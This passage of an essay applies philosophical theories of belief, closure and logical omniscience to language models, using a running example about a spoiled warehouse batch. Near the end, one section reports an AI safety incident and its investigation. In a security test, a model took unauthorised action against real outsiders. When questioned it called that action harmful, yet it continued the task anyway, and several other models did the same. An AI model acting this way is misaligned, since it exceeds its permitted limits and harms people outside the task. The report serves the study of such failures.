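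Whether coherence implies closure depends on what coherence includes. Consistency alone does not imply closure, since a model that believes the temperature and the rule but has no opinion on whether staff must discard batch 14 has not contradicted itself. Herrmann and Levinstein add a requirement they call richness, under which a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and".

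Suppose a probe marks every sentence true or false, always gives a sentence and its negation opposite marks, and never marks all the sentences in an inconsistent set true. If it marks the temperature and the rule true, it must also mark "staff must discard batch 14" true, because otherwise it would mark the negation true and contradict the premises. By the same reasoning, if it marks the axioms true, it must mark the theorem $T$ true, even though the proof takes ten thousand steps. Probabilities give the same result, since the consequences of premises with probability 1 also have probability 1.

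Requiring perfect coherence across every sentence therefore means requiring logical omniscience again. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by requiring only that beliefs be consistent "or near enough". A model can meet that standard and still fail to draw the conclusion about batch 14, especially if the probe can also return a neutral reading.

### A norm that a model can break

Hofweber and colleagues ask separately whether a model *ought* to be coherent. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs are a sign that something has gone wrong. But a pretrained model learns from text whose writers constantly contradict one another, so if its states are contradictory, it may just have learned the text well. On their view, a model ought to be coherent only once it also aims at truth, as it can after fine-tuning for truthfulness. Even then, it is hard to tell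 whether a model that contradicts itself is being irrational or faithful to its training text.

Their argument about full belief supports only a ban on contradictory beliefs, which cannot all be true. A model that believes the temperature and the rule but doesn't draw the conclusion may have no false beliefs. Their argument about credences goes further. It uses the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a model's credences and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better.

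Suppose the model's credence that both premises are true is 0.9, but its credence that staff must discard batch 14 is only 0.3. Since the premises entail the conclusion, there are three possibilities, and credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score better in all of them:

| How things are | Score for 0.9 and 0.3 | Score for 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true, conclusion true | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| A premise false, conclusion true | 1.30 | 0.52 |
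| A premise false, conclusion false | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate however things turn out. Hofweber and colleagues rely on this general result. It gives a model that aims at accuracy a reason not to be confident in the premises while doubting the conclusion they entail.

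The requirement to draw obvious conclusions is still a norm, and a model can break it. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave coherence out of their definition of credence. On their account, a model whose credences in a statement and its negation don't fit together still has those credences, and is irrational to that extent. A toaster is not irrational, because no norms of belief apply to it. The norm even counts against closure as a rule for attributing beliefs. If believing the premises already amounted to believing the conclusion, no model could believe only the premises, and the norm would have nothing to forbid.

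### Reports that are true because the conclusion follows

In *Belief or consequences*, the linguists Tancredi and Sharvit (2022) argue that an everyday report of the form "Pete believes that p" is true if the person judging it can infer p from Pete's beliefs combined with some of the judge's own. In an example they take from earlier work, Pete is an expert on teaching tennis who thinks that every six-year-old can learn to play in ten lessons. He has never heard of Ann, who is six, but Ann's aunt would still be speaking truly if she told Ann's father that Pete believes Ann can learn in ten lessons.

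By the same reasoning, a manager who knows the temperature of batch 14 can correctly say that the model believes staff must discard it, even if the model knows only the general rule and has no record of the batch. This supports the generous reading, but that reading then can't help us decide whether the model lied. A model that has never heard of batch 14 is not lying when it tells a customer that it knows of no reason to discard it.

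Tancredi and Sharvit limit what the judge may add. The judge can add that whatever holds of all six-year-olds holds of Ann, but not an arbitrary conditional. Otherwise, someone who knows that Mary believes 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 could add "if Mary believes that, then $i^i$ is a real number" and conclude that Mary believes $i^i$ is real, though she has no concept of a real number. They admit that they cannot yet explain why the limit falls there. They allow ordinary inferences such as modus ponens among the believer's own beliefs, so this part of their theory is open to the chaining argument.

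They also do not use their own analysis of "believe" everywhere. They define *common ground*, the beliefs that the parties to a conversation share and take one another to share, in terms of each person's internal beliefs. If they used their analysis of "believe" here, a statement that everyone accepts could count as common ground even when one speaker thinks another does not accept it. It would be enough that she can infer the statement from something else she thinks the other accepts. Anyone who wants to know what was behind the model's reply to the customer has the same reason to look at its internal beliefs rather than at what it would ordinarily be said to believe.

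### Which inferences a believer has to make

On one well-known view, drawing conclusions is part of believing. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to match a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions people associate with that belief. These include saying there is beer in the fridge when asked, looking there when one wants a beer, being surprised to find none, and concluding that there is something in the fridge. But no single disposition is necessary, so someone can miss a conclusion and still have the belief.

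How much a lapse counts depends on the excuse for it. If a man says nothing about his beer because speaking would set off a bomb, his silence is no evidence against his belief. An apparent failure to reason correctly is a weaker excuse, and can leave a person somewhere between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel notes that people often answer a yes-or-no question correctly but cannot come up with the same answer to an open question, as happens to him with the surnames of college acquaintances. The batch 14 case is very similar. If asked directly, the model agrees that staff must discard the batch, but it does not say so when a customer asks whether anything is wrong.

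Schwitzgebel would say that once someone has described what the model does in each situation, there is no further fact about what it "really" believes. The generous and strict readings would then both be too definite. But his account is also hard to apply to language models, because it treats conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, as central to belief. If models have no such experiences, they only partly match the stereotype of any belief.

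The most damaging objection to the argument for closure comes from Christopher Cherniak, in *Feasible Inferences*. He agrees that an agent must be able to make some inferences. But he thinks the logical ability a rational agent needs has a "cluster structure", in which some inferences are required but no particular one is. In later work on human memory, Cherniak (1983) contrasts this minimal rationality with the ideal rationality that philosophers usually assume. A minimally rational believer generally sees the direct consequences of her beliefs, but becomes less reliable as inferences get harder.

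If that is right, the argument goes wrong at its third step. Beliefs have to combine often enough to help predict behaviour, but they need not combine every time. Which reading suits the model depends on what it does with other batches. Suppose customers ask about a hundred batches that the warehouse stored above 8 °C. If the model warns them about 95, the best description is that it believes the rule and the temperatures but missed a few conclusions, including the one about batch 14. If it warns them about none, and recites the rule only when an employee asks for it, the strict reading is more plausible.

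## Explicit, implicit and compartmentalised belief

A model that recites the storage rule to employees but never uses it with customers might believe the rule in one sense but not another, or in one setting but not another. Logicians and philosophers have worked out both ideas in detail, mainly to fix a problem in the standard model of belief, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962.

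### Hintikka's model

Hintikka's model is the basic version of the worlds framework that Bjerring's proof is about. In this model, every world is complete and consistent, and a person believes whatever is true in every world compatible with her beliefs. Hintikka preferred to call the worlds "scenarios", and *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* quotes his complaint that the usual name is "a symptom of intellectual megalomania".

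In Hintikka's model, an agent believes whatever is true in every world that its beliefs leave open. Let $p$ be "the warehouse stored batch 14 above 8 °C" and $q$ be "staff must discard batch 14". If a language model believes $p$ and $p \to q$, both are true in all the worlds its beliefs leave open, so $q$ is too, and the language model believes $q$. The same reasoning applies to the theorem $T$, however long its proof, and to every logical truth, since logical truths hold in all worlds. Logical omniscience therefore follows directly from Hintikka's definition of belief, whereas the chaining argument derives it through a long series of easy steps.

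Robert Stalnaker (1991) asked what kind of idealisation this is. A physicist who ignores friction leaves out something small that she can add back later, but ignoring the work of reasoning is much more drastic. As Stalnaker pointed out, it makes no sense to describe a logically omniscient agent as computing anything, because it has nothing left to work out. Yet the doubt about batch 14 is whether the model did a short computation. The idealisation may instead be a standard for judging real reasoners. In that case it bears on what the model ought to believe, and leaves open what it did believe when the customer wrote in.

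*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) explains that Stalnaker also had a reason to think closure might not be an idealisation. He held, roughly, that to believe something is to be in a state that, under the best conditions, one would be in only if it were true. Similarly, if a thermometer reads 12 °C only when the room is at 12 °C, then it reads 12 °C only when the room is above 8 °C, and this requires no inference. On this view, people automatically believe the consequences of their beliefs, and the puzzle is why they so often seem to miss them.

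### Two kinds of belief

One solution is to distinguish a system's *explicit* beliefs, such as stored items or ready answers, from its *implicit* beliefs, which we attribute to it only because they follow from the explicit ones. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), the computer scientist Hector Levesque developed a logic with a separate operator for each. Implicit belief works much as in Hintikka's model. For explicit belief, Levesque replaced possible worlds with *situations*. A situation can be partial, with some statements neither true nor false in it, or inconsistent, with some statements both true and false.

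Partial situations let a believer lack explicit belief in some logical truths. If a situation includes nothing about batch 20, then "the warehouse stored batch 20 above 8 °C or it did not" is not true in that situation. Inconsistent situations make modus ponens fail for explicit belief. The logic treats $p \to q$ as "either not $p$, or $q$". If $p$ is both true and false in a situation, and $q is not true there, then $p \to q$ is still true there because "not $p$" is true. A model whose beliefs leave this situation open can explicitly believe $p$ and $p \to q$ without explicitly believing $q$.

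This gives a plausible verdict on batch 14 but explains it oddly. The model misses the conclusion only because its beliefs leave open that the warehouse both did and did not store the batch above 8 °C. A clerk who forgets to connect two files does not have a contradictory view of the temperature. Levesque's account also still counts every consequence in a weaker logic as explicitly believed, however long its derivation.

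Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), offer an alternative based on awareness. The idea is that someone must be aware of a concept before she can have explicit beliefs involving it. If $E$ stands for explicit belief, $I$ for implicit belief and $A$ for awareness, then

$$Ep \leftrightarrow (Ip \wedge Ap)$$

This works well for a person who has never come across the concept of a real number, but it doesn't help with batch 14. A model that explicitly believes $p \to q$ must be aware of every concept in $q$, because $q$ is part of $p \to q$. So if it also explicitly believes $p$, it explicitly believes $q$. It would even explicitly believe $T$, provided the axioms contain all the theorem's vocabulary. A logician can avoid these results by listing the whole statements the model is aware of and leaving $q$ off the list, but such a list can fit any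 pattern of missed conclusions, so it doesn't explain why the model missed them.

The distinction is simplest for a system with a *belief base*, a stored list of facts. In *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, Lorini and Romero count everything on the list as an explicit belief and everything deducible from it as an implicit belief. The company's database could fit this description exactly. A language model's weights contain no such list. The nearest equivalent is the text in its prompt, but the model can doubt or ignore that text, so a sentence's presence in the prompt does not make it a belief.

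Logicians can also give each agent its own closure function $C$, which takes a set of statements and returns the ones that the agent derives from them. The function can be incomplete and might, for instance, include modus ponens but not reasoning by cases. If the agent's conclusions are reused as premises until applying the function again adds nothing, so that $C(C(X)) = C(X)$, then an agent with modus ponens believes the last statement in the company's chain of 999 conditionals. If conclusions aren't reused, someone has to decide how many rounds of derivation to count, as with limited depth. A closure function is a good way to record what a particular model derives, but only testing the model can show which function is right.

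Isaac Levi's distinction between commitment and performance suggests a better way to understand implicit belief. On his view, Hintikka's model correctly describes what a believer is committed to, and she can bring her performance closer to those commitments through training or with aids such as pencil and paper. Room to write a chain of thought is a similar aid for a language model. Saying that the model "implicitly believed" that staff must discard batch 14 then means that its explicit beliefs entailed this, not that it had a second kind of mental state. It gives no reason to suspect that the model was hiding anything from the customer.

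### Several bodies of belief in one mind

The other solution keeps Hintikka's worlds but gives one mind several sets of them. *Fragmentation* is the view that one mind holds several bodies of belief, each active in different circumstances, and does not automatically combine them. Bjerring and Tang retell David Lewis's example of his own beliefs about Princeton. Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true, and he could hold all three only because he had never put them together. Stalnaker said more generally that someone can be in two stable belief states at once, each evident in a different kind of situation.

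Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so the beliefs within it are consistent and closed under entailment. If the temperature of batch 14 is in one fragment and the storage rule is in another, neither fragment needs to contain the conclusion. This explanation is more natural than Levesque's because it requires no contradiction about the temperature.

In Stalnaker's version, a person believes whatever is true throughout *at least one* of her fragments. The model therefore believes the temperature and the rule even when neither is active. But by this standard, a person can also have contradictory beliefs. If one of Lewis's fragments contained both the street's direction and the fact that the railway was parallel to it, he believed that the railway ran east to west and also believed that it ran north to south.

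Fragmentation cannot explain why people miss logical truths, since every fragment contains all of them. Stalnaker answers that people who seem ignorant of logic or mathematics are often ignorant of what certain words or symbols express. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives an everyday parallel, in which someone outside in a T-shirt might say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows it is warmer than 10 °C, which is the same temperature, but not what "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to. A model could go wrong in the same way if the warehouse had logged batch 14 at 53.6 °F. But both the log and the rule are in Celsius, so if the model fails to draw the conclusion, the cause must be something else.

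### Elga and Rayo's access tables

Elga and Rayo turn fragmentation into a theory that can be used to make calculations. They start with two people trying to complete a crossword entry with four blanks followed by "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT". He can access the information to answer that question, but not to fill in the blanks.

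Elga and Rayo describe a mind using an *access table*. Each row pairs a type of situation, which they call a *choice condition*, with the credences available to the agent in it. A rational agent chooses the option with the best expected outcome, using the credences in the row for its current situation.

The table below gives invented numbers for batch 14. $W$ is "the warehouse stored batch 14 above 8 °C" and $R$ is "staff must discard any batch stored above 8 °C". For simplicity, we assume there is no other reason to discard the batch, so staff must discard it exactly when $W$ and $R$ are both true.

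| Situation | $W$ | $R$ | $W$ and $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for the temperature | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| An employee asks about the rules | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| A customer asks whether anything is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Someone asks whether $W$ and $R$ are both true | 0.98 | 0.98 | at least 0.96 |

The "at least 0.96" follows from a requirement called *local coherence*. In any situation some statements are *salient*, meaning that the agent is attending to them in particular. Elga and Rayo require credences to obey the usual laws for "not", "and" and "or" when they apply to salient statements, but not for every statement in the language. When someone asks whether $W$ and $R$ are both true, both statements are salient, so

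$$P(W \wedge R) = P(W) + P(R) - P(W \vee R) \ge 0.98 + 0.98 - 1 = 0.96$$

Suppose again that a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a needless discard, so that the threshold for discarding is a credence of 0.1. When someone asks the direct question, the model should discard batch 14. When the customer asks whether anything is wrong, the model's credence is only 0.01, so it should release the batch if it has to choose between the two.

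But Elga and Rayo also treat thinking as something an agent can choose to do. In one of their examples, Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. Before deciding, he works through the sentence piece by piece. Each piece makes some logical information available in every row of his table, until he sees that the sentence cannot be true and turns down the bet.

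The model could likewise check the temperature and the rule before replying. If discarding a sound batch is a loss of 1, releasing batch 14 without checking has an expected loss of $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$. Any check that would settle the question at a loss of less than 0.09 is therefore worth making. So the model can be at fault for not checking the batch even if, when it replied, it did not believe anything was wrong.

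The table does not directly show what the model believes. Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb is to attribute a whole family of beliefs and desires to someone if it predicts roughly the same behaviour as the table does. On their view, a high credence in *some* row is not enough for belief, because the person stuck on the crossword would then believe both that "dreamt" is a word spelled that way and that it isn't. They also don't require a high credence in *every* row, since he does know the word.

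By this standard, it is reasonable to say that the model believes both the temperature claim and the rule, since it states each when asked. As on Dennett's approach, it is less clear whether the model believes the conclusion, because attributing that belief predicts only some of what the model does. The answer depends on how closely the belief must match the model's behaviour, which Elga and Rayo leave open.

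### Why fragments are not enough

Bjerring and Tang object that an agent with a fragmented mind is still omniscient within each fragment. Suppose a logic student has a few axioms in one fragment and understands them. The same fragment contains the general rule of modus ponens, that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" express truths, so does "B". Every world in the fragment is consistent and complete. So if the axioms and the rule are true in all of these worlds, the first sentence that follows by modus ponens is true in all of them too, and so is the next. The student therefore knows everything that modus ponens can derive from the axioms, however long the derivation.

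A defender of fragmentation could deny that the axioms and the rule are ever in the same fragment. But if minds are that fragmented, people might not draw even the simplest conclusions. The defender could instead say that the student knows the general rule but fails to recognise a particular instance of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that she understands both premises, so it is hard to see what she fails to recognise.

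Elga and Rayo can answer that a step isn't obvious until its conclusion is salient. Bjerring and Tang respond by imagining someone who is attending to $S_1$, $S_2$ and their conjunction, "$S_1$ and $S_2$". The sentence "$S_2$, and $S_1$ and $S_2$" follows in one step and contains nothing new, so it seems that it should be salient too. Perhaps attention is limited and longer sentences use up more of it. That is plausible for people, but then the limits of attention, rather than the division into fragments, explain the failure to take the step.

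This objection, like Jago's point about premises written on one page, is serious for the theorem $T$. It matters less for batch 14, because nobody has put the two premises together. So fragmentation could explain why the easy inference is missed, even if it doesn't explain every missed conclusion.

Schwarz doubts that fragmentation is the right kind of account. People can often put two or three relevant facts together but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation theory that explains this. In his example, a poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player already knew where his opponent's bishop could go and how he could reply, so a friend who explained the mistake would not tell him any new facts. Schwarz suggests thinking of the mind as a large store of information in many formats. To act well, a person has to retrieve the right information in the format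 the task requires. This can fail because the conversion is too hard or the store is badly indexed.

Fragmentation seems to describe a language model well. The model may be able to retrieve the temperature of batch 14 when someone asks for it, but not when a customer asks whether anything is wrong. Fragmentation and Schwarz's account predict different results when a user states all the premises in one question. If separate compartments are the only problem, the model should draw the conclusion. If it still fails when the facts are in an awkward format, or when there are eight of them, Schwarz's account is better.

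### Which entity holds the premises

All these theories assume that one believer holds both premises, but the three conversations about batch 14 may not involve a single believer. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe the main candidates for the believer. One is the model itself, defined by its architecture and weights. Another is a *physical instance*, a piece of hardware running the model. A third is a *virtual instance*, the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware is involved. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead for virtual entities tied to threads of conversation. A thread can continue even if the company switches to a different model partway through.

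As Beckmann and Butlin explain, Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for the believer partly because it does not change during a conversation, and partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts to form a coherent whole. Hardware is an even worse candidate. A company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. If the chip were the believer, a chip that happened to serve both employees and the customer would believe both premises, even though no information had passed between the conversations.

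Jonathan Birch goes further and denies that anything mind-like persists through a conversation, arguing that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also passes on a great deal of information from its earlier internal processing. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This is a good reason to treat a conversation as a natural compartment. If the customer had mentioned the temperature earlier, the model's later replies could have drawn on what it computed then.

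Where the premises came from also matters. If the company trained the model on its temperature logs and its rules, every virtual instance has both facts in its weights, and the one that replied to the customer is like a person who knows both but fails to connect them. If each employee instead pasted the relevant document into their own conversation, the instance that replied to the customer never had either fact. The three instances are then like three clerks who went to the same school, and closure does not apply to them because it is a rule about what *one* believer believes. If the facts are in a database that every instance can search, the customer's instance could have found the answer, and perhaps should have looked, but it did not yet believe the premises.

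Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on *personas*, the characters that a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant. Researchers have found directions in models' activations that correspond to such characters. The believer could be a persona within one conversation or a persona that recurs across conversations. If it recurs, the same assistant may have answered both employees and the customer, and we can ask about closure again, with the conversations as its fragments. But if the company's prompts set up a meticulous records clerk for employees and a cheerful sales assistant for customers, there may be two believers using the same weights. Beckmann and Butlin think neither persona view is easy to dismiss.

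Smolin and Wilder found that one run of a model helps to predict another, so conversations are only partly separate. But a long conversation can change a model's stated beliefs. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7 per cent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2 per cent after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' tool choices, which the researchers treated as signs of belief, changed in line with the stated beliefs.

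A model's belief about a logged temperature is probably harder to change than a moral or political opinion. Even so, a model that affirms both premises in a new conversation may not hold them at the end of a long one. A better way to find out what the model believed when it replied to the customer is to copy that conversation up to the reply and ask the copy.

### A judgement that did not govern what a model did

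The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used this method after a serious incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how a model, during a security test, took unauthorised action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's work just before the harmful step and added different amounts of evidence that the target was a real outsider. From each version, they either let the model continue or asked it directly about what it was doing.

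Given enough evidence, the model usually answered that the action would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But when it continued the task from the same summary, it took the action anyway. Five of the six other models tested also often took actions that, when asked, they called harmful.

Both versions of the model had the same summary, so missing evidence cannot explain the difference. A natural explanation on Elga and Rayo's theory is that the question and the task are different choice conditions, and the judgement about harm was available only for answering the question. What the models wrote gives this some support. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it went ahead included any explicit reasoning about harm.

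The model may instead have had the opposite belief during the task, since it often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the target was simulated. Or it may have believed that the action was harmful but given more weight to finishing the task, in which case the problem was with its goals. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which fits any of these explanations.

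The result also depended on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the target was a real person, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models. Questioning even an exact copy can therefore mislead us about what was guiding the original.

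## Confidence in each premise without confidence in the conclusion

Divided memory or limited reasoning can make a believer miss a conclusion. But someone with neither problem could still believe every premise of a valid argument and doubt its conclusion, because premises are rarely certain and small doubts add up. No amount of computing power would remove this objection to closure across several premises.

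### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961, and Makinson retells it in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012). A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize.

1. It is rational to believe a statement if its probability is high enough, even if it is not certain.
2. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing, which is surely high enough.
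3. So it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose.
4. If it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe their conjunction, the two joined by "and".
5. So it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose.
6. But it is also rational to believe that one ticket will win.

Kyburg blamed step 4, and joked that people who insist on it everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". He objected that rejecting step 1 instead, and believing only what is certain, would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. It would also leave the model with no belief about the temperature of batch 14, since sensors sometimes fail. A stricter standard short of certainty doesn't help either, because a large enough lottery will defeat any standard below 1. *Against Belief Closure* gives a version with 1,000 tickets for a standard of 0.999.

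Makinson came across the preface paradox in 1964, as a graduate student who knew nothing of Kyburg's work. He noticed that the author of a mathematics textbook admitted in the preface that errors must remain. The argument against closure runs:

1. A careful author rationally believes each claim in her book.
2. Long books nearly always contain errors, so she also rationally believes that at least one of her claims is false.
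3. If rational belief is closed under conjunction, it is rational for her to believe that all her claims are true.
4. It would then be rational for her to believe that all her claims are true and also that one of them is false.
5. It is never rational to believe both a statement and its negation.
6. So rational belief is not closed under conjunction.

This argument does not use probabilities, so one cannot reject it just by denying that high probability is enough for belief. Makinson originally drew a different conclusion from it, that a person can be rational while holding beliefs she knows cannot all be true.

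Talbott's (2005) review of David Christensen's book *Putting Logic in its Place* retells Christensen's example of how odd closure would be in practice. A historian thinks that two colleagues check their facts better than he does, yet he expects reviewers to find errors in their new books. Closure requires him to believe that his own new book has none. If a society offers a large prize for any history book in which nobody finds an error within a year, then under closure he should expect to win, and perhaps turn down a good deal on a used car because he will soon be able to afford his dream car.

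### How quickly doubts add up

Let the *uncertainty* of a statement be 1 minus its probability. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ entail $q$, then $q$ can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, so

$$1 - P(q) \;\le\; (1 - P(p_1)) + \dots + (1 - P(p_n))$$

Makinson traces this bound to George Boole in 1854 and Ernest Adams in 1966. Suppose the model's credence is 0.95 that the warehouse stored batch 14 at 12 °C, and 0.95 that staff must discard any batch stored above 8 °C. The conclusion's uncertainty is then at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, so a coherent credence that staff must discard batch 14 is at least 0.90. With more premises, the guarantee soon disappears:

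| Premises, each at 0.95 | Guaranteed probability that all are true | Probability if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |

The guaranteed figure is for the worst case, in which no two premises are false together. At the other extreme, if all twenty claims depend on one sensor and are either all true or all false, the probability that they are all true is 0.95. The conclusion can be more probable than the conjunction of the premises, since it may be true even if a premise is false.

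These figures matter most on the *threshold view*, which says that believing something is having a credence in it at or above some level $t$, less than 1. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, trace the view to John Locke and credit the philosopher Richard Foley with developing it. If each premise has an uncertainty of $\varepsilon$, the bound guarantees belief in the conclusion only when $1 - n\varepsilon \ge t$, which gives

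$$n \le \frac{1-t}{\varepsilon}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a believer can safely combine up to two premises at 0.95, ten at 0.99 or a hundred at 0.999. If the premises are independent, the limit of a hundred rises only to 105. If the premises are exactly at the threshold, $\varepsilon = 1 - t$ and $n = 1$, so even two premises may be too many.

The bound also limits how inconsistent a coherent believer can be. If a set of beliefs cannot all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1, so if belief requires a probability of at least 0.9, the set must contain at least ten beliefs. This fits Makinson's remark that the lottery would be much less convincing with only a dozen tickets.

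Deriving $p_{1000}$ from the company's manuals takes a thousand premises, $p_1$ and the 999 conditionals. If each is independently 0.999 probable, the probability that they are all true is about 0.37. A perfect reasoner could therefore affirm every sentence in the manuals and still not believe $p_{1000}$. The obvious-inference rule fails here even though every step is easy, because each step adds another uncertain premise.

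The theorem $T$ does not have this problem. Its proof takes ten thousand steps but uses only a few axioms. If there are five axioms and a perfect reasoner has credence 0.999 in each, its credence in $T$ should be at least 0.995, however long the proof is. Real reasoners should be less confident because they may have made a mistake in the proof. Talbott points out that a colleague found an error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so when Wiles presented a second proof, it would have been irrational for him to be as sure of the theorem as of the premises. Doubt about $T$ comes from the reasoner's limits, but even a perfect reasoner could doubt $p_{1000}$.

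### Giving up closure across several premises

Christensen and Foley both accept that rational beliefs need not be closed under conjunction. Christensen argues that logic applies directly to degrees of confidence instead. For example, if one statement entails another, a rational person is at least as confident of the second as of the first. A writer can then be confident of each claim in her book and doubt that they are all true, without violating the constraints that logic places on her confidence.

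Foley supports this with a game that Clarke describes in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*. A player knows that exactly nine of ten cups cover a pea. She predicts whether there is a pea under each cup, winning a dollar for every correct answer and paying a dollar for every wrong one. If she says "pea" every time, she is certain to be wrong once and to win 8 dollars overall. If she guesses which cup is empty, she wins 10 dollars one time in ten and 6 dollars otherwise, an average of 6.40 dollars. So the best policy can be one that she knows will include a mistake.

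Talbott objects that perfectly coherent credences still require logical omniscience. On Christensen's view, for example, anyone who knows the definition of pi should be practically certain that its trillionth digit is 2. Someone who hasn't looked it up would do better to give each possible digit a probability of about a tenth. Talbott suggests that a theory could require credences to respect only short and simple consequences of the probability laws. Such a theory would be more realistic, but it would again need an account of which steps count as simple.

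Makinson takes a middle position, treating conjunction as a "lossy" rule that can lose a little probability each time it is used. It is safe to use a few times if the premises start well above the threshold. It also cannot turn two premises that are each more than 0.5 probable into an impossible conclusion, because they must have some chance of both being true. On this approach, it is fine to combine the two premises about batch 14, but not a thousand sentences from the manuals.

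He also suggests tolerating inconsistent beliefs when it takes many of them to produce the inconsistency, and when removing it would take a lot of effort. An author could recheck her whole book, but at some point further checking stops being worth the effort. Neither condition holds for a model that believes both that the warehouse kept batch 14 at 12 °C all week and that it kept the batch at 5 °C all week, because only two beliefs conflict and someone can check the log.

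### Keeping closure with stable beliefs

It is tempting to conclude that nobody can require high probability for belief and also keep closure. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, shows that this is wrong. Thorn explains the idea in *Against Deductive Closure*, and accepts that it refutes an argument he had once used himself. Call a statement $s$ *stable* if it remains more likely than not whatever compatible evidence comes in:

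$$P(s \mid e) > 0.5 \quad \text{for every } e \text{ that is consistent with } s \text{ and has } P(e) > 0$$

On Leitgeb's theory, a rational person has one strongest belief, which is stable, and believes exactly what follows from it. She therefore believes whatever her beliefs jointly entail. Leitgeb also proves that everything she does not believe is less probable than her strongest belief, so belief still has a probability threshold, but it varies with the person and the context.

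The theory avoids the lottery paradox because the belief "ticket 1 will lose" is not stable. Anyone who learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2 would give that belief a probability of only 0.5. The same is true for every other ticket, so a rational person does not believe that any particular ticket will lose.

Stability does allow the model to believe the conclusion about batch 14. If the two premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that both are true is about 0.90. Evidence compatible with both can only rule out other possibilities, so it never lowers this figure. "Both premises are true" is therefore stable, so the model can believe it and everything that follows from it.

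With more claims, the theory gives stranger results. If thirteen independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that they are all true is 0.51, so a person can believe all of them. Adding a fourteenth such claim lowers that probability to 0.49, and she can no longer believe any of them. To believe even one, she would have to rule out the possibility that it alone is false. Stability would then require her to rule out every possibility that is no more likely, including those in which just one of the other claims is false. Only the possibility that all fourteen are true would remain, but its probability is below 0.5, so she cannot believe that either.

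The fourteenth claim could be about something unrelated. Thorn objects to this general kind of dependence, arguing that whether a belief is rational should depend only on factors such as the evidence for it, how the person came to believe it, its subject matter, what is at stake and how cautious the person is. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* also argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. Leitgeb could reply that the person regains her beliefs in a context where the fourteenth claim isn't under consideration. He would need that reply constantly for a language model, because it answers questions about thousands of unrelated things.

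Leitgeb also argues that giving up closure has a price. *The Review Paradox* (2013) presents this argument as a sequel to the preface paradox, about how beliefs change over time. It can be put like this:

1. Suppose someone believes $A$ and believes $B$, and then learns for certain that $A$ is true.
2. She already believed $A$, so learning it should not change what she believes. She still believes $B$.
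3. Now that $A$ is certain, "$A$ and $B$" is exactly as probable as $B$.
4. If two statements are equally probable, a rational person believes both or neither, so she now believes "$A$ and $B$".
5. Learning $A$ did not change what she believes, so she already believed "$A$ and $B$".

Someone who holds the threshold view should reject the second step. Suppose the threshold is 0.92 and the model's credences in the two premises about batch 14 are independent and both 0.95. The model believes each premise, but its credence in their conjunction is only about 0.90, so it does not believe the conjunction. If an engineer then confirms the temperature beyond doubt, this credence rises to 0.95, and the model comes to believe the conjunction after being told only what it already believed. This drawback seems acceptable, because the model was not certain of the temperature before.

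### Changing what counts as a serious possibility

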